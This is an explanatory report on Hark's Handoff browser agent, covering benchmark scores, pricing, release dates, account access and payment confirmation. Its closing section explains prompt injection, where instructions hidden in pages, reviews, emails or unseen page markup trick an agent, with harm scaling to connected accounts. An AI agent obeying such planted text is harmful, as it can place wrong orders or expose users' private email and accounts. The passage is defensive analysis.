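Site owners who want agents to use their sites can make this easier with WebMCP, a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft developed. It lets a page provide functions that an agent can call directly, so the agent does not have to find and click the right buttons. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools.

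For example, an airline's developer might add a function called "search flights" to the booking page. The developer describes in plain language what the function does and lists its inputs: two airports, a date and the number of passengers. The browser passes this description to the agent, which supplies the values. The page's own code then runs the search and returns the flights. Developers can also label an existing form so that an agent can use it in the same way.

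Unlike most APIs, these functions run inside the open page and can use the user's logged-in session. They would avoid much of the trouble with booking forms, because the agent could submit a date directly and the function could reject a return flight that leaves before the outbound flight. The agent would still have to decide whether the user wants to pay for a bag.

WebMCP also lets a site choose which functions to offer agents. A shop could offer functions for searching and filling a basket but none for paying, so the customer has to complete the purchase. A shop that doesn't want agents can offer none. Hark's press release did not mention WebMCP, and Handoff does not depend on it.

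## What the August test scores and prices show

Hark's main evidence for Handoff in August was a score of 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of browser agents on live websites. People outside Hark judged the attempts, and the score put Handoff first on the test's leaderboard by one task. Hark also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Handoff on a second test, WebTailBench v2, and that Handoff's token prices were far below GPT-5.5's.

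### How Online-Mind2Web works

Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley built Online-Mind2Web because they suspected that an older test, WebVoyager, made browser agents look too good. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and several developers had reported scores near 90% on it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, it solved 22% overall and only about 3% of the hard ones.

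Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. More than half come from an earlier collection, Mind2Web, and the researchers wrote 75 new ones for busy sites. Tasks go out of date as websites change. When the researchers checked 650 of the older tasks, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated solution. They promised to replace any broken task with one of similar difficulty.

A task's difficulty depends on how many steps a person needed to complete it. In the paper, 83 tasks are easy (up to five steps), 143 are medium (six to ten) and 74 are hard (eleven or more). The invented pad thai order would probably count as hard. The agent must start on a given website, without searching Google, and each task is scored as a pass or a fail.

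At least two people judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled any disagreement. By this standard, OpenAI's Operator passed 61.3% of the tasks in early 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 passed 56.3%, while the four other agents passed about 30% each. Mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors. It often missed limits on numbers and dates, which would matter for someone who wants a flight under $300 on a Friday.

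Because human judging is slow, the researchers also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which uses a language model. The model lists the task's key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and rating. It then scores each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It uses those screenshots and the list of the agent's actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human ones 85.7% of the time.

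WebJudge is useful for a developer who wants to know whether last week's changes helped, but it is too coarse to rank the best agents of 2026. At a disagreement rate of 14.3%, it would disagree with people on about 43 of 300 tasks, while the top two agents on the leaderboard failed only seven and eight. Some of its mistakes cancel out because it wrongly passes some attempts and wrongly fails others, but its overall success rates were still off by 3.8 percentage points on average, or about 11 tasks.

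### Handoff's 97.7%

Handoff passed every easy and hard task and 95.04% of the medium tasks, according to the leaderboard in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Careerflow, a company that supplies human reviewers to AI developers, judged the attempts. The Ohio State researchers had outsourced this work so that they could review submissions within days, according to the OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* (Kohli, 2026) announced the company's role on 1 July, five weeks before Hark's preview.

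Several reviewers judge each attempt, and a further check resolves their disagreements. A developer pays $3,500 for a full set of 300, and part of the fee goes to the Ohio State group. The developer pays the same whether the agent passes or fails, so the fee itself gives Careerflow little reason to be lenient.

A bigger weakness is that the developer runs the agent and sends in the recordings. Reviewers can see whether an attempt succeeded, but they may not be able to tell whether it was the agent's first attempt at that task. The tasks are also public, though developers are not supposed to train on them under the leaderboard's rules. Nothing suggests that Hark broke the rules, but outsiders cannot check whether it trained on the tasks because it has not disclosed its training data.

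Handoff's overall score works out to 293 of 300 tasks. Navigator n1.5, a browser agent from the startup Yutori, came second with 97.3%, or 292 tasks. Either agent would probably score slightly differently on another 300 tasks of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, is about 95.3% to 98.9% for Handoff and about 94.8% to 98.6% for Navigator. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the scores don't show which agent is better.

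The two agents may not have attempted the same tasks. Handoff's 95.04% on medium tasks fits 134 passes out of 141, and those seven failures were its only ones. With the 143 medium tasks in the paper, the closest possible scores are 95.1% (136 passes) and 94.4% (135 passes). Yutori's 96.5% fits 138 passes out of 143. The organisers had probably replaced or reclassified a few tasks between the two submissions, and one changed task could be enough to erase Handoff's lead.

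All seven failures were medium tasks, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time if failures were equally likely on every task. The failed tasks may have had something in common, such as the same awkward website. The difficulty levels are also based only on a task's length, so a short task on a confusing page can be harder for an agent than a long one on a clear page. Handoff's 100% score on hard tasks therefore doesn't mean that it can do any long errand.

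The test also leaves out some problems Handoff faces in ordinary use. The researchers removed tasks with vague instructions and websites with strong protection against bots. Adcock's loosely worded bouquet order would be a poor fit for such a test, and a shop that blocks Handoff would not appear in it. Users should therefore expect more than seven failures in 300 errands.

### GPT-5.4's 92.8% and the missing models

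Hark compared Handoff's score with those of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OpenAI score, 92.8%, belongs to GPT-5.4, although some reports attribute it to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the same figure for the model when it works from screenshots alone, up from 70.9% for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. VentureBeat and Enterprise DNA (2026) also name GPT-5.4 in their accounts of Hark's comparison.

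A customer's comment in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* also supports this. According to the comment, Opus 4.8 scored 84% on Online-Mind2Web, a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 must have scored below 84% in that comparison. eCommerceNews attributes the comment to Miguel Gonzalez, the tech lead at Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents. Browserbase may have set up the test differently from OpenAI, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own announcement.

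The scores come from several testers:

| Agent or model | Score | Who reported or judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 97.7% | Human reviewers at Careerflow |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | Leaderboard entry, with human judging |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Hark's comparison; Browserbase reported 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | Yutori, with human judging |
| Operator | 61.3% | Xue and colleagues, with human judging |

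Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web*, a list of published results, notes that Yutori measured Google's 69.0% and that WebJudge gave the same model 57.3%, so the choice of judge alone moved the score by almost 12 points. VentureBeat names Google's model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the list's entry is for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a version made for operating screens, and Hark probably used that score.

The scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 also seem to come from a different procedure, because no whole number of passes out of 300 gives 92.8% or 84.1%. The testers must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. Handoff's lead of almost five points over GPT-5.4, or about 15 tasks, is too large to attribute to chance. But some of it could come from differences in the judging, the exact tasks, or the software that connected each model to its browser.

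Hark did not compare Handoff with GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, then the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. VentureBeat considered this a reason to doubt that Handoff's score was the best ever. Hark could easily have afforded to test both models itself, since human judging would have cost $3,500 per model, plus the cost of running them. But even a perfect score would have beaten Handoff's by only seven tasks, so Online-Mind2Web could not have shown a large advantage for either model.

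Another agent may already have beaten Handoff's score. In February, Jain (2026) wrote in *Online Mind2Web* that no one else could beat the result of Blink, a browser agent from Nanite Foundry. Careerflow, which reviewed Blink's attempts, says that Blink reports a perfect score at all three levels. Careerflow does not date that score or include Blink in its leaderboard, so the score could be more recent than Hark's. Even so, Handoff's result can no longer safely be called the "highest ever."

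As of November 2026, Handoff was still first on Careerflow's leaderboard, with Navigator n1.5 second. The leaderboard had only five entries, and none was for GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, so Handoff's first place is little evidence of how it compares with the best models available by the end of the year. The leaderboard's scores for ACT-2, a GPT-5.4-based agent from the company Enhans, also appear to be a mistake, because they are identical at every level to those Steel.dev lists for the older ACT-1.

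### WebTailBench v2 and Hark's own measurements

Hark reports that Handoff scored 68.6% on WebTailBench v2, behind GPT-5.5 at 72.3% and just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 66.9%. Microsoft researchers released the first version of this test in 2025 to cover errands that other tests had neglected, including comparing prices between shops and buying several items from a list. Hark built Handoff for similar errands.

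This result conflicts with Hark's description of Handoff as the best web-browsing agent in the world, though Hark deserves some credit for publishing a comparison that its own agent lost. The three models look roughly equal on this test. If the second version has about 600 tasks, as the first did, chance could easily explain both the 3.7-point gap and Handoff's 1.7-point lead over Opus 4.8.

The scores are more useful for estimating how often errands fail. Handoff failed about one task in 43 on Online-Mind2Web, but almost one in three on WebTailBench v2. Online-Mind2Web is now so easy for the top agents that their scores barely differ. Agents still have plenty of room to improve on WebTailBench v2, so a clear lead there would be better evidence that one agent is stronger than another.

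Hark also ran an internal test. Such tests are valuable during development because a company can choose tasks that match what its customers want. But the results are weak evidence for buyers, because Hark chose the tasks and the passing standard and could keep improving Handoff on the same tasks until the score was high.

Hark's speed measurements have a similar problem. According to VentureBeat, Hark timed the competing models in its own testing environment, and nobody outside the company had verified the results. Hark mainly measured latency, the delay before a model responds. A model running close to Hark's browsers could respond sooner than one that Hark reached over the internet through another company's API, even if both models were equally fast. Hark's customers would benefit from the shorter delay, but it would not show that Hark's model was faster.

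The model's latency is also only part of the time an errand takes. If an errand needs 12 actions, and each takes two seconds for the model to respond and three for the page to load, the errand takes 60 seconds. Halving the model's response time would save 12 seconds, but three extra actions at the original speed would add 15 seconds.

The number of actions can vary a lot between agents. For each task an agent completed successfully, Xue and colleagues divided its number of actions by the number a person needed, then averaged the ratios. Operator took 2.6 times as many actions as a person and spent up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks, partly because it explored websites and rechecked its work. Other agents took about as many actions as a person but got stuck more often. A fair speed test would therefore time whole errands and report how many succeeded.

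### Token prices

Hark gave Handoff's price as $0.18 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens. The model reads input tokens, which include the request, the page and earlier actions, and writes output tokens, which include any reasoning and its actions. Hark compared these prices with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, which SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* confirms are that model's standard prices.

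GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 and $15, half of GPT-5.5's $5 and $30. The 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web is GPT-5.4's score, so comparing Handoff with that score and GPT-5.5's prices mixes figures from two different models.

If an errand takes 20 actions, and the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 300 for each one, the errand uses 200,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens. These numbers are hypothetical because Hark has not published how many tokens an errand uses.

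| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | $0.036 | $0.014 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.50 | $0.09 | $0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.00 | $0.18 | $1.18 |

For the same number of tokens, Handoff costs less than a twentieth as much as GPT-5.5 and about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.4. Reading accounts for most of the cost for all three, because the agent has to read a page before every action but writes only a little.

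For the same reason, discounts on repeated input can change the comparison. An agent often resends the model much of the same material, such as the request and the history of actions. OpenAI charges only $0.25 per million tokens for GPT-5.4 input that it has recently processed and stored. If 80% of the input in the example qualified, GPT-5.4's cost would fall from $0.59 to $0.23. Handoff would still be cheaper at $0.05. Hark might also offer a discount.

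Handoff's low price suggests that its undisclosed base model is fairly small, since smaller models need less computation per token. Hark could also be charging less than its costs to attract customers, as startups often do. Most people will use Handoff through Hark Pro instead of paying by the token, so the low price matters to them mainly because it affects how many errands Hark can afford to include.

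### The cost of a finished errand

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task, because agents differ in how many tokens they use. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists Online-Mind2Web results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with two agent programs, which control the browser and decide how much of each page to send to the model. The model passed 36.67% of the tasks for $246 with SeeAct and 40% for $1,577 with Browser Use, according to the leaderboard's *SeeAct* and *Browser Use* pages.

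In two tests of the same model, each successful task cost about $2.24 with SeeAct and $13.14 with Browser Use. Handoff may use more tokens per action than an agent that reads only screenshots. It would need more than 23 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to cost as much, which seems unlikely, but a smaller difference would still reduce its cost advantage.

Expensive models sometimes use fewer tokens, too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 needs significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same programming tasks. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Tops Benchmarks, Costs 2x* cites tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis in which the effective cost rose by only about 20%, although the price per token had doubled. That would mean GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens. It is uncertain whether browsing would show similar savings, because an agent that clicks through a website has to read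 each page however well it reasons.

A higher price doesn't guarantee better results either. In one comparison on the Princeton leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both passed 29% of the tasks, but the o3 run cost $372 and the Gemini run cost $9. These models are older, and the leaderboard has paused adding new ones, but the comparison shows that Hark's combination of a low price and a high score is plausible.

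Failed errands also cost money. If an agent fails halfway and the user asks it to try again, somebody pays for the tokens twice. A wrong order or booking can cost the user much more. Let *c* be the token cost of one attempt, *p* the chance of success and *L* the average loss when an errand fails. The expected cost of an attempt is then

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

With the WebTailBench v2 scores and the token costs above, the expected cost per task is $0.05 + 0.314*L* for Handoff and $1.18 + 0.277*L* for GPT-5.5, where *L* is the average cost of a failure. Handoff is cheaper if *L* is below about $31, and GPT-5.5 is cheaper if it is above that. A failed search for a dentist might waste a few minutes, but a flight booked for the wrong day could easily cost more than $31.

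This calculation assumes that the small difference between the two WebTailBench scores is real and that both models use the same number of tokens. It omits the cost of running the virtual computer and the time the user spends checking the result. But even at $25 per failure, one percentage point of reliability is worth $0.25, or five times Handoff's total token cost in the example. For errands that involve spending money, a more reliable Handoff would therefore be worth more to users than a cheaper one.

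## From the August application list to the October release

When Hark published Handoff's scores and prices on 5 August 2026, the public could only apply for access. Hark said that anyone would be able to try the agent later that summer. It released Handoff on 6 October, at least two weeks after summer ended, as part of Hark Pro, its assistant for web, iOS and Android.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the public could do |
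|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Hark published a press release and a research preview | Read about Handoff, watch a demonstration, apply for access |
| 4 October | Adcock offered a free paid plan to the first 100,000 sign-ups | Sign up for the offer |
| 6 October | Hark released Hark Pro | Use Handoff, free or with a subscription |
| 30 October | The press reported a Mac app | Use Hark's assistant through the app |

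### The announcement of 5 August

Hark said in its press release that it had spent "the better part of a year" on AI that can use the web. That was most of the time the company had existed. The financial data company Barchart's copy of the release is stamped 10:00, without a time zone. Adcock also announced Handoff on X, and VentureBeat and TechCrunch covered it. It isn't clear which of them published first.

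The press release linked to the research preview, which set out Hark's methods and test results. It also linked to a form where people could "register for first access". Mehta called this a waitlist. Hark did not explain in the press release how it would choose among registrants or when the first would get access.

The openings of some reports made Handoff sound more available than it was. Mehta wrote in the headline that Hark "previews" its agent, but in the first sentence that the company had "launched" it that day, and later in the article that Hark planned to release its platform by the end of the summer. VentureBeat used the phrase "unveils first product" in its headline.

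Companies use the term "research preview" differently, so it didn't make clear whether the public could use Handoff. When OpenAI released Operator as a research preview in January 2025, subscribers to its most expensive plan could use it immediately. Hark's research preview was a publication about an agent that the public couldn't use.

A beta is a later stage, in which a company lets a limited group use an unfinished product. The company may review applications and admit people in batches so that it can fix problems before many people run into them. Anthropic did something similar when it opened its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers. In a general release, anybody in a supported country can sign up and use the product. On 5 August, Hark was taking applications for a product that had reached neither stage.

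### The promised summer release

In its May funding announcement, Hark promised early access to its platform in the summer. In its August press release, it said that "anyone" could try Handoff "later this summer", with the first release of its software platform. Mehta's date, the end of the summer, is consistent with this.

Hark did not define summer, but 6 October is too late by any usual definition. Hark Pro arrived 29 days after Labor Day (7 September in 2026), which Americans often treat as the end of the season, and 14 days after the autumn equinox (22 September in US time zones). Someone who applied on the day of the announcement waited 62 days for the public release.

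There is no public evidence that any applicant used Handoff in August or September. "First access" could have meant entry to a beta before everyone else, or only an early invitation on release day, in which case the application list worked as a mailing list.

A beta would have helped people outside Hark as well as the company. Its users could have reported how often shops blocked Handoff, how it handled vague requests and how long ordinary errands took. Without such reports, people deciding whether to try Handoff in early October had little information beyond Hark's demonstrations and test results.

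A delay of a few weeks is common for a startup's first product, but Hark's competitors were moving quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work became able to use some signed-in sites six weeks before the public could use Handoff. Meta launched Muse in September, and Amazon soon blocked it. By the time Hark released Handoff, it faced more competition, and at least one large shop had become openly hostile to outside agents.

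In its press release, Hark explained the August announcement of Handoff only by saying that it was sharing its methods and benchmarks before making the feature available. Hark is not known to have explained why the release was delayed until October.

### The offer to the first 100,000 sign-ups

On 4 October, two days before the release, Adcock posted that the first 100,000 people to sign up would get a paid plan for free. Hark's cheaper paid plan costs $20 a month, so 100,000 subscriptions to it would be worth $2 million a month at full price. The cost to Hark would depend on how much people used them.

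The 100,000 figure was a limit on the offer, not a count of sign-ups. Even a full list would be weak evidence that people found Handoff useful, since signing up for something free takes little commitment. ChatGPT agent started with a large audience and reportedly lost most of it. A much better measure of Handoff's success would be how many people still give it errands several weeks after joining.

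### Hark Pro

Hark Pro is a broader product than the agent Hark previewed in August. Wong, who saw it in a video call with Chowdhury, reported that Hark describes it as an "operating system for your life". People use the assistant through a website or phone app, and it starts Handoff when a request requires a browser.

Chowdhury compared today's chatbots to the old command-line terminals, where people controlled a computer by typing instructions. Hark wants to do for AI what the original Macintosh's graphical interface did for desktop computers. Wong was not entirely convinced, because the home screen was still mostly a box for typing requests. The main differences were the suggestions and information about the user's life that Hark Pro displays around the box.

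The suggestions appear as a stack of cards once the user has connected their email and other services. A card might remind the user that a colleague is waiting for an approval, or suggest checking in for a flight or uploading receipts to Ramp, a service for managing company expenses. The feature is fairly familiar, though Hark describes the assistant in general terms as "proactive". Wong had seen versions of it from Google, Apple and Samsung, but Hark's looked more like part of an operating system.

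The cards could still matter for Handoff, because a blank text box does little to show people what an agent is for. A card that offers to check them in for tomorrow's flight suggests a specific errand when it needs doing. This only helps if the suggestions are usually right, because a user who has to dismiss ten bad cards to find a good one may stop looking.

Hark's example was a trip to the cinema. Hark says that Hark Pro can buy the ticket and find good seats, then look into parking, offer to reserve a space in the nearest garage and send the user the QR code for getting in. It is supposed to spread these steps out so that each arrives when the user needs it.

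This is harder than the errands in the August preview, most of which end when an order or booking goes through. The cinema and the garage may use different websites, and the parking reservation has to cover both the film and the walk to the cinema. If the user changes to a later showing, the assistant also has to change the parking. Wong could not confirm that Hark Pro can do all this, and had not yet tried it with a personal account when the article came out on release day.

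### What the free and paid plans include

Anyone can use Hark Pro for free. According to Wong, a subscription costs $20 a month for twice the free allowance or $100 a month for ten times the free allowance. Both plans cost $10 a month for each multiple of that allowance, so the larger one has no bulk discount.

Users can't tell from these multiples how many errands they can run with Hark Pro, because they would also need to know the size of the free allowance and how much of it a typical errand uses. An order that takes Handoff 12 actions may use much less than a search across ten dentists' websites. OpenAI's monthly message limits for ChatGPT agent were easier to interpret.

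Handoff's token prices give a rough idea of what Hark could afford. At the hypothetical $0.05 per errand from the earlier comparison, $20 would pay for the tokens in 400 errands. The real allowance could be far smaller, because Hark also has to pay for the virtual computers and the rest of Hark Pro, including reading users' email to find suggestions.

Free access is still an advantage for Handoff. Its competitors Operator and Claude for Chrome were both limited at first to plans costing at least $100 a month. Someone curious about Handoff can try it on a few of their own errands before paying anything, and the results would be more informative to them than a score on Online-Mind2Web.

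### The Mac app and regional limits

Hark released its assistant for the Mac at the end of October, a little over three weeks after the first release. Vargas reported on 30 October that the Mac version was also free, with higher usage limits for subscribers. Mac owners could already try Handoff through Hark Pro on the web. The Mac app is Hark's latest known product release as of early December.

Vargas also noted that memory, the feature that lets the assistant learn about a user over time, is restricted in some regions. Hark has presented memory as central to its products since March, and Hark Pro uses it to choose what each user sees in its panels, which are small information displays.

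Limits on memory would probably make errands less convenient but not prevent them. An assistant that remembers a user's address, usual detergent and dislike of spicy food can fill in those details when the user asks for shopping or dinner. Without memory, the user may have to include them in each request or answer more questions. Two people on the same Hark Pro plan could therefore have quite different experiences depending on where they live.

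### Hardware after August

Hark's plans for devices became no more specific during the rollout. In March, Adcock expected the first devices shortly after Hark's first model. In May, Hark said it would introduce devices "designed specifically for these systems" after its first software release. In its August press release, Hark said only that its first hardware product was in development. When Hark Pro came out in October, Hark told Wong it wasn't ready to share anything about hardware.

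In the August press release, Hark called its Handoff research a critical step towards consumer electronics with personalised AI at their core. An agent that runs in the cloud suits that goal because a small device would not need to display a website or have the computing power to run a browser. The device could take a spoken request, send it to Hark's servers and ask the user to confirm the result. But Hark has not said that its first device will work this way.

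Chowdhury told Wong that Hark's goal was almost "to build the mouse" for AI. The phrase could describe a physical device or a new way of using software.

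## How users hand over control and take it back

To run an errand, Handoff needs a request from the user and usually access to one of their accounts. The user may also have to step in partway, for example to type a password or approve a payment. Hark's August press release covered little of this. The October release showed more, mostly through one demonstration to a journalist.

| Stage | Described in August | Seen or reported in October |
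|---|---|---|
| Request | The user hands off a task | The user types into Hark Pro or starts from a suggestion |
| Accounts | Users can connect existing accounts | Users can connect their email and other services |
| The agent's work | Handoff clicks buttons and fills in forms | A small window shows what it is doing |
| Payment | "End-to-end" dinner orders; the press release mentions no stop | The agent stopped for the user to confirm payment |
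| Takeover and return | Not in the press release | Not part of the demonstration |

### The request

A Hark Pro user types the request into a text box that Hark calls the composer. The wording is the user's first means of control. For example, "Order dinner from Lotus Kitchen for under $30, and ask me if anything has sold out" gives the agent a budget and a rule for handling a common problem.

The user can also start from one of Hark Pro's suggestion cards. According to Wong, a card might propose authorising a delivery or paying for something. This saves typing, but the user is approving a task they didn't write. If the card is based on an email, its details are only as reliable as that email, so a convincing fake invoice could lead to a suggestion to pay it.

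### What a connected account gives the agent

A delivery account usually holds the user's addresses, a payment card and a list of past orders. In the invented pad thai order, the agent used its first two actions to enter an address that a connected account would already have. The order history also lets the agent understand a request for "the usual". Shops normally show only the last few digits of a saved card, so the agent can pay without reading the full number.

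Saved details can also cause mistakes. If the user moved last month and the account still defaults to the old address, an agent that uses that address without checking will send dinner to the wrong place.

A login typically gives the agent much more access than one errand requires. Once the agent's browser is logged in to a website, the agent can do almost anything there that the user can. An agent that logs in to LinkedIn to research candidates can also open the user's private messages, and one that logs in to an airline's site to book a flight may be able to cancel another flight.

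Email is the most sensitive account Hark Pro asks for. Other websites send password-reset links and security codes there, so someone who controls a person's email can often get into their other accounts.

Users can limit the damage an agent can do by giving it access to fewer files and accounts. Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies AI in business, advises users of one of Anthropic's agents to grant access only to the files and accounts they are comfortable with it using on its own. TeamDay, which offers agents a hosted browser, recommends keeping unrelated accounts in separate browser profiles, each with its own cookies, so that an agent that goes wrong in the shopping profile isn't logged in to the user's bank. Hark may separate accounts in a similar way, but its press release gives no details.

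### Stored logins and how to revoke them

Users commonly connect an account in one of two ways. They can log in through the agent's browser, which then stores the site's cookies. Or they can approve specific permissions, such as reading email but not sending it, on the service's own page. The service then gives the agent's maker a token, a long code that works only for those permissions, and the maker never receives the password. Large email providers offer this second method, but most restaurants and small shops don't.

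Some agents also keep login details in a vault. Nous Research's Hermes agent has a tool that fills in saved logins, cards, addresses and security codes. With a vault, the agent interrupts the user less often, but it keeps a lot of valuable information in one place.

Neither Hark's press release nor Wong's article explains which of these methods Hark uses, whether it stores passwords, or how a user disconnects an account. How long a session lasts depends partly on the website. A bank may log a customer out after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep a customer logged in for months. The session's length also depends on whether Hark keeps the virtual computer after a task, which is still unclear.

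Users can end a session without relying on Hark. Many websites list the devices logged in to an account and have a button that logs them all out, and changing the password often does the same. Ending the session on the website is safer than only deleting the cookies from Hark's computer, because a copy could still work until the website ended the session. For an account connected by token, the user can usually withdraw permission in the email provider's settings.

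### The activity window

Users can watch Handoff while it works. *Hark Pro 亮相主打隱私保護 AI 助理可直接操作電腦* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, describes a small window in which Hark Pro shows how the agent completes each task. Hark's August press release did not mention such a window.

A live view is useful when something goes visibly wrong, such as the agent choosing the wrong branch of a restaurant. It is much less useful to someone who has gone to do something else, as Handoff is meant to allow. A written record would suit that person better, because they could check it afterwards. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), auto browse, the agent in Google's Chrome browser, keeps a log of its reasoning in the browser tab, and Chrome marks the background pages it visited as agent activity in the browsing history. 何 does not mention a lasting record for Hark Pro, or say whether the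 user can click inside the window to correct the agent.

### The DoorDash order

The clearest evidence of how Handoff returns control comes from the video call with Wong, when Chowdhury used it to order a Filet-O-Fish. Handoff spent several minutes on DoorDash's website, partly on what Wong describes as "verifying payment". It then stopped, leaving only the payment for Chowdhury to confirm.

When Wong objected that the DoorDash app would have been quicker, Chowdhury replied that an agent lets people choose whether to spend their time tapping through an app or doing something else while the AI works in the background. Chowdhury was using the time to talk to Wong "while it's doing it on my behalf".

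Zapier, which makes automation software, raised the same objection to the first computer-use agents, writing that doing a task yourself was almost certainly faster. Chowdhury's reply is a good one if the errand needs little attention, which depends on how often the agent stops. Suppose that ordering by hand would take 90 seconds. A Handoff user who spends 15 seconds typing the request and 20 checking the basket saves 55 seconds. If they also have to spend a minute logging in to DoorDash halfway through, they spend 5 seconds more than they would have ordering by hand.

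Wong doesn't mention a login, so Chowdhury probably connected the DoorDash account before the call. Wong also doesn't say whether Chowdhury confirmed the payment or whether the burger arrived.

### Where the agent stops

The October demonstration suggests that Hark wants users to approve purchases, whereas its August phrase "end-to-end" could have meant that Handoff would pay for dinner without asking. The demonstration included only one order, so it's still unclear whether Handoff always stops before paying or whether users can turn the confirmation off.

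What makes the agent stop also matters. A developer can train the model to ask before it pays, but the model may occasionally fail to ask. Alternatively, the software around the model can block the payment until the user approves it. According to Berschadski, Google takes the second approach, and Chrome itself requires a person's approval before auto browse completes a high-stakes action. The model can't skip that step by mistake, provided that Chrome recognises the action as high-stakes.

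This can be difficult, because many actions that are hard to undo don't look like payments. A free trial may turn into a subscription, and a restaurant may charge for a missed reservation. Google's examples of actions that need approval include finalising a contract and sending a mass email. In Hark's recruiting example, the recruiter can't easily take back a message to a candidate. Hark did not say in its press release whether the recruiter would approve each message first.

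### Takeover for passwords, security codes and human checks

To confirm a payment, the user makes one decision and may only have to press a button in Hark Pro. In a takeover, the user operates the agent's browser directly. Neither Hark's press release nor Wong's article describes a takeover mode for Handoff. The name refers to handing tasks to the agent, so it doesn't show whether users can take over the browser.

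OpenAI's Operator agent also ran its browser in the cloud. According to *Introducing Operator*, the agent asked the user to take over when a site required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs). The user then typed and clicked in Operator's browser. OpenAI said Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered during the takeover.

This kept the password away from the model, but the password still had to pass through OpenAI's computers to reach the website, because the browser was running there. The same would be true of a password typed into Handoff's browser.

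Each kind of check causes a different problem for an agent:

- A password stays valid until the user changes it, so a leaked one can do harm for a long time.
- A security code is useless after a short time, often 30 seconds for a code from an app. If the user is away from their phone, the errand has to wait, and an airline may release the seats it was holding.
- A human check exists to keep programs out. An agent that solved one by itself would be defeating the site's protection, which could give the site another reason to block it.
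- A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key, usually on the user's phone or laptop. A browser in a data centre can't normally reach that key, so the user may need another way to log in.

TeamDay tells its agents to stop at all four and ask the user for the missing step. If the user types a security code into the chat, the model can read it, but the code soon expires. A password typed into the chat may stay in the conversation's history, so it is better to enter passwords by controlling the browser directly, as long as the company really does stop recording.

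### Returning control to the agent

After a takeover, the agent looks at the page again and continues from there. This is simple if the user only typed a password, but harder if they changed something else.

Suppose the user takes over the pad thai order to log in and also adds a mango dessert to the basket. The agent's history includes the request for two dishes and its own clicks, but not what the user did. When the agent resumes, it finds three items in the basket. It might assume it added the dessert by mistake and remove it. It might also find an item left in the basket from last week and keep it, assuming the user wanted it.

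The agent can't distinguish these cases from the page alone. It could ask the user what changed, or the software could give it a summary of the user's actions with passwords left out. The user can also avoid the problem by leaving a short note, such as "I added a dessert, leave it in". Wong's demonstration ended at the payment, so it did not test whether Handoff can resume an errand after a person has used its browser.

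### Mistaken purchases and unread approvals

Handoff failed about one in 43 tasks on one of its two August tests and almost one in three on the other. Only some such failures would lead to a mistaken purchase, because an agent that gets stuck may never reach the checkout. A failure is expensive when the agent appears to have succeeded, such as when it orders the right dish to the wrong address.

A confirmation step catches the agent's mistakes only if the user reads it. Suppose the agent prepares 100 orders and five are wrong. With the same agent and confirmation screen, a user who checks each order carefully might catch four of the mistakes and pay for one, while a user who barely looks might catch one and pay for four.

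Reading carefully also becomes harder as the agent improves, because a user who has approved 50 correct orders in a row has little reason to study the next one. And the request for approval may arrive several minutes after the user has turned to something else. Being able to do something else is the benefit that Chowdhury described.

A confirmation screen with only a total and a "Confirm" button gives the user very little information. A better one could begin with anything that differs from the request or from past orders, such as "Medium spice (you asked for mild)" or "New delivery address". The user would then have to read one line instead of the whole basket. Wong's article doesn't describe what Chowdhury's confirmation screen displayed.

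Confirming payments also does not prevent mistakes that happen earlier. Zapier recounts that while Anthropic was preparing videos for the 2024 launch of Claude's computer use, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. A rule about payments would not have prevented this, since no payment was involved.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads to trick it into making a mistake. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page together, as one series of tokens. Training teaches the model to give the request priority, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

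Ordinary errands expose an agent to a lot of text from strangers, including product reviews, LinkedIn profiles and emails. Handoff also reads a web page's underlying structure, which can contain text that the page never displays. A user could therefore watch the activity window the whole time and still not see the text that misled the agent.

The harm an attacker could do depends on which accounts the agent can use. If the user has connected only a delivery account, an attacker might cause a wrong order or learn the user's address. If the user has also connected email, the attacker might read private messages or reach other accounts.

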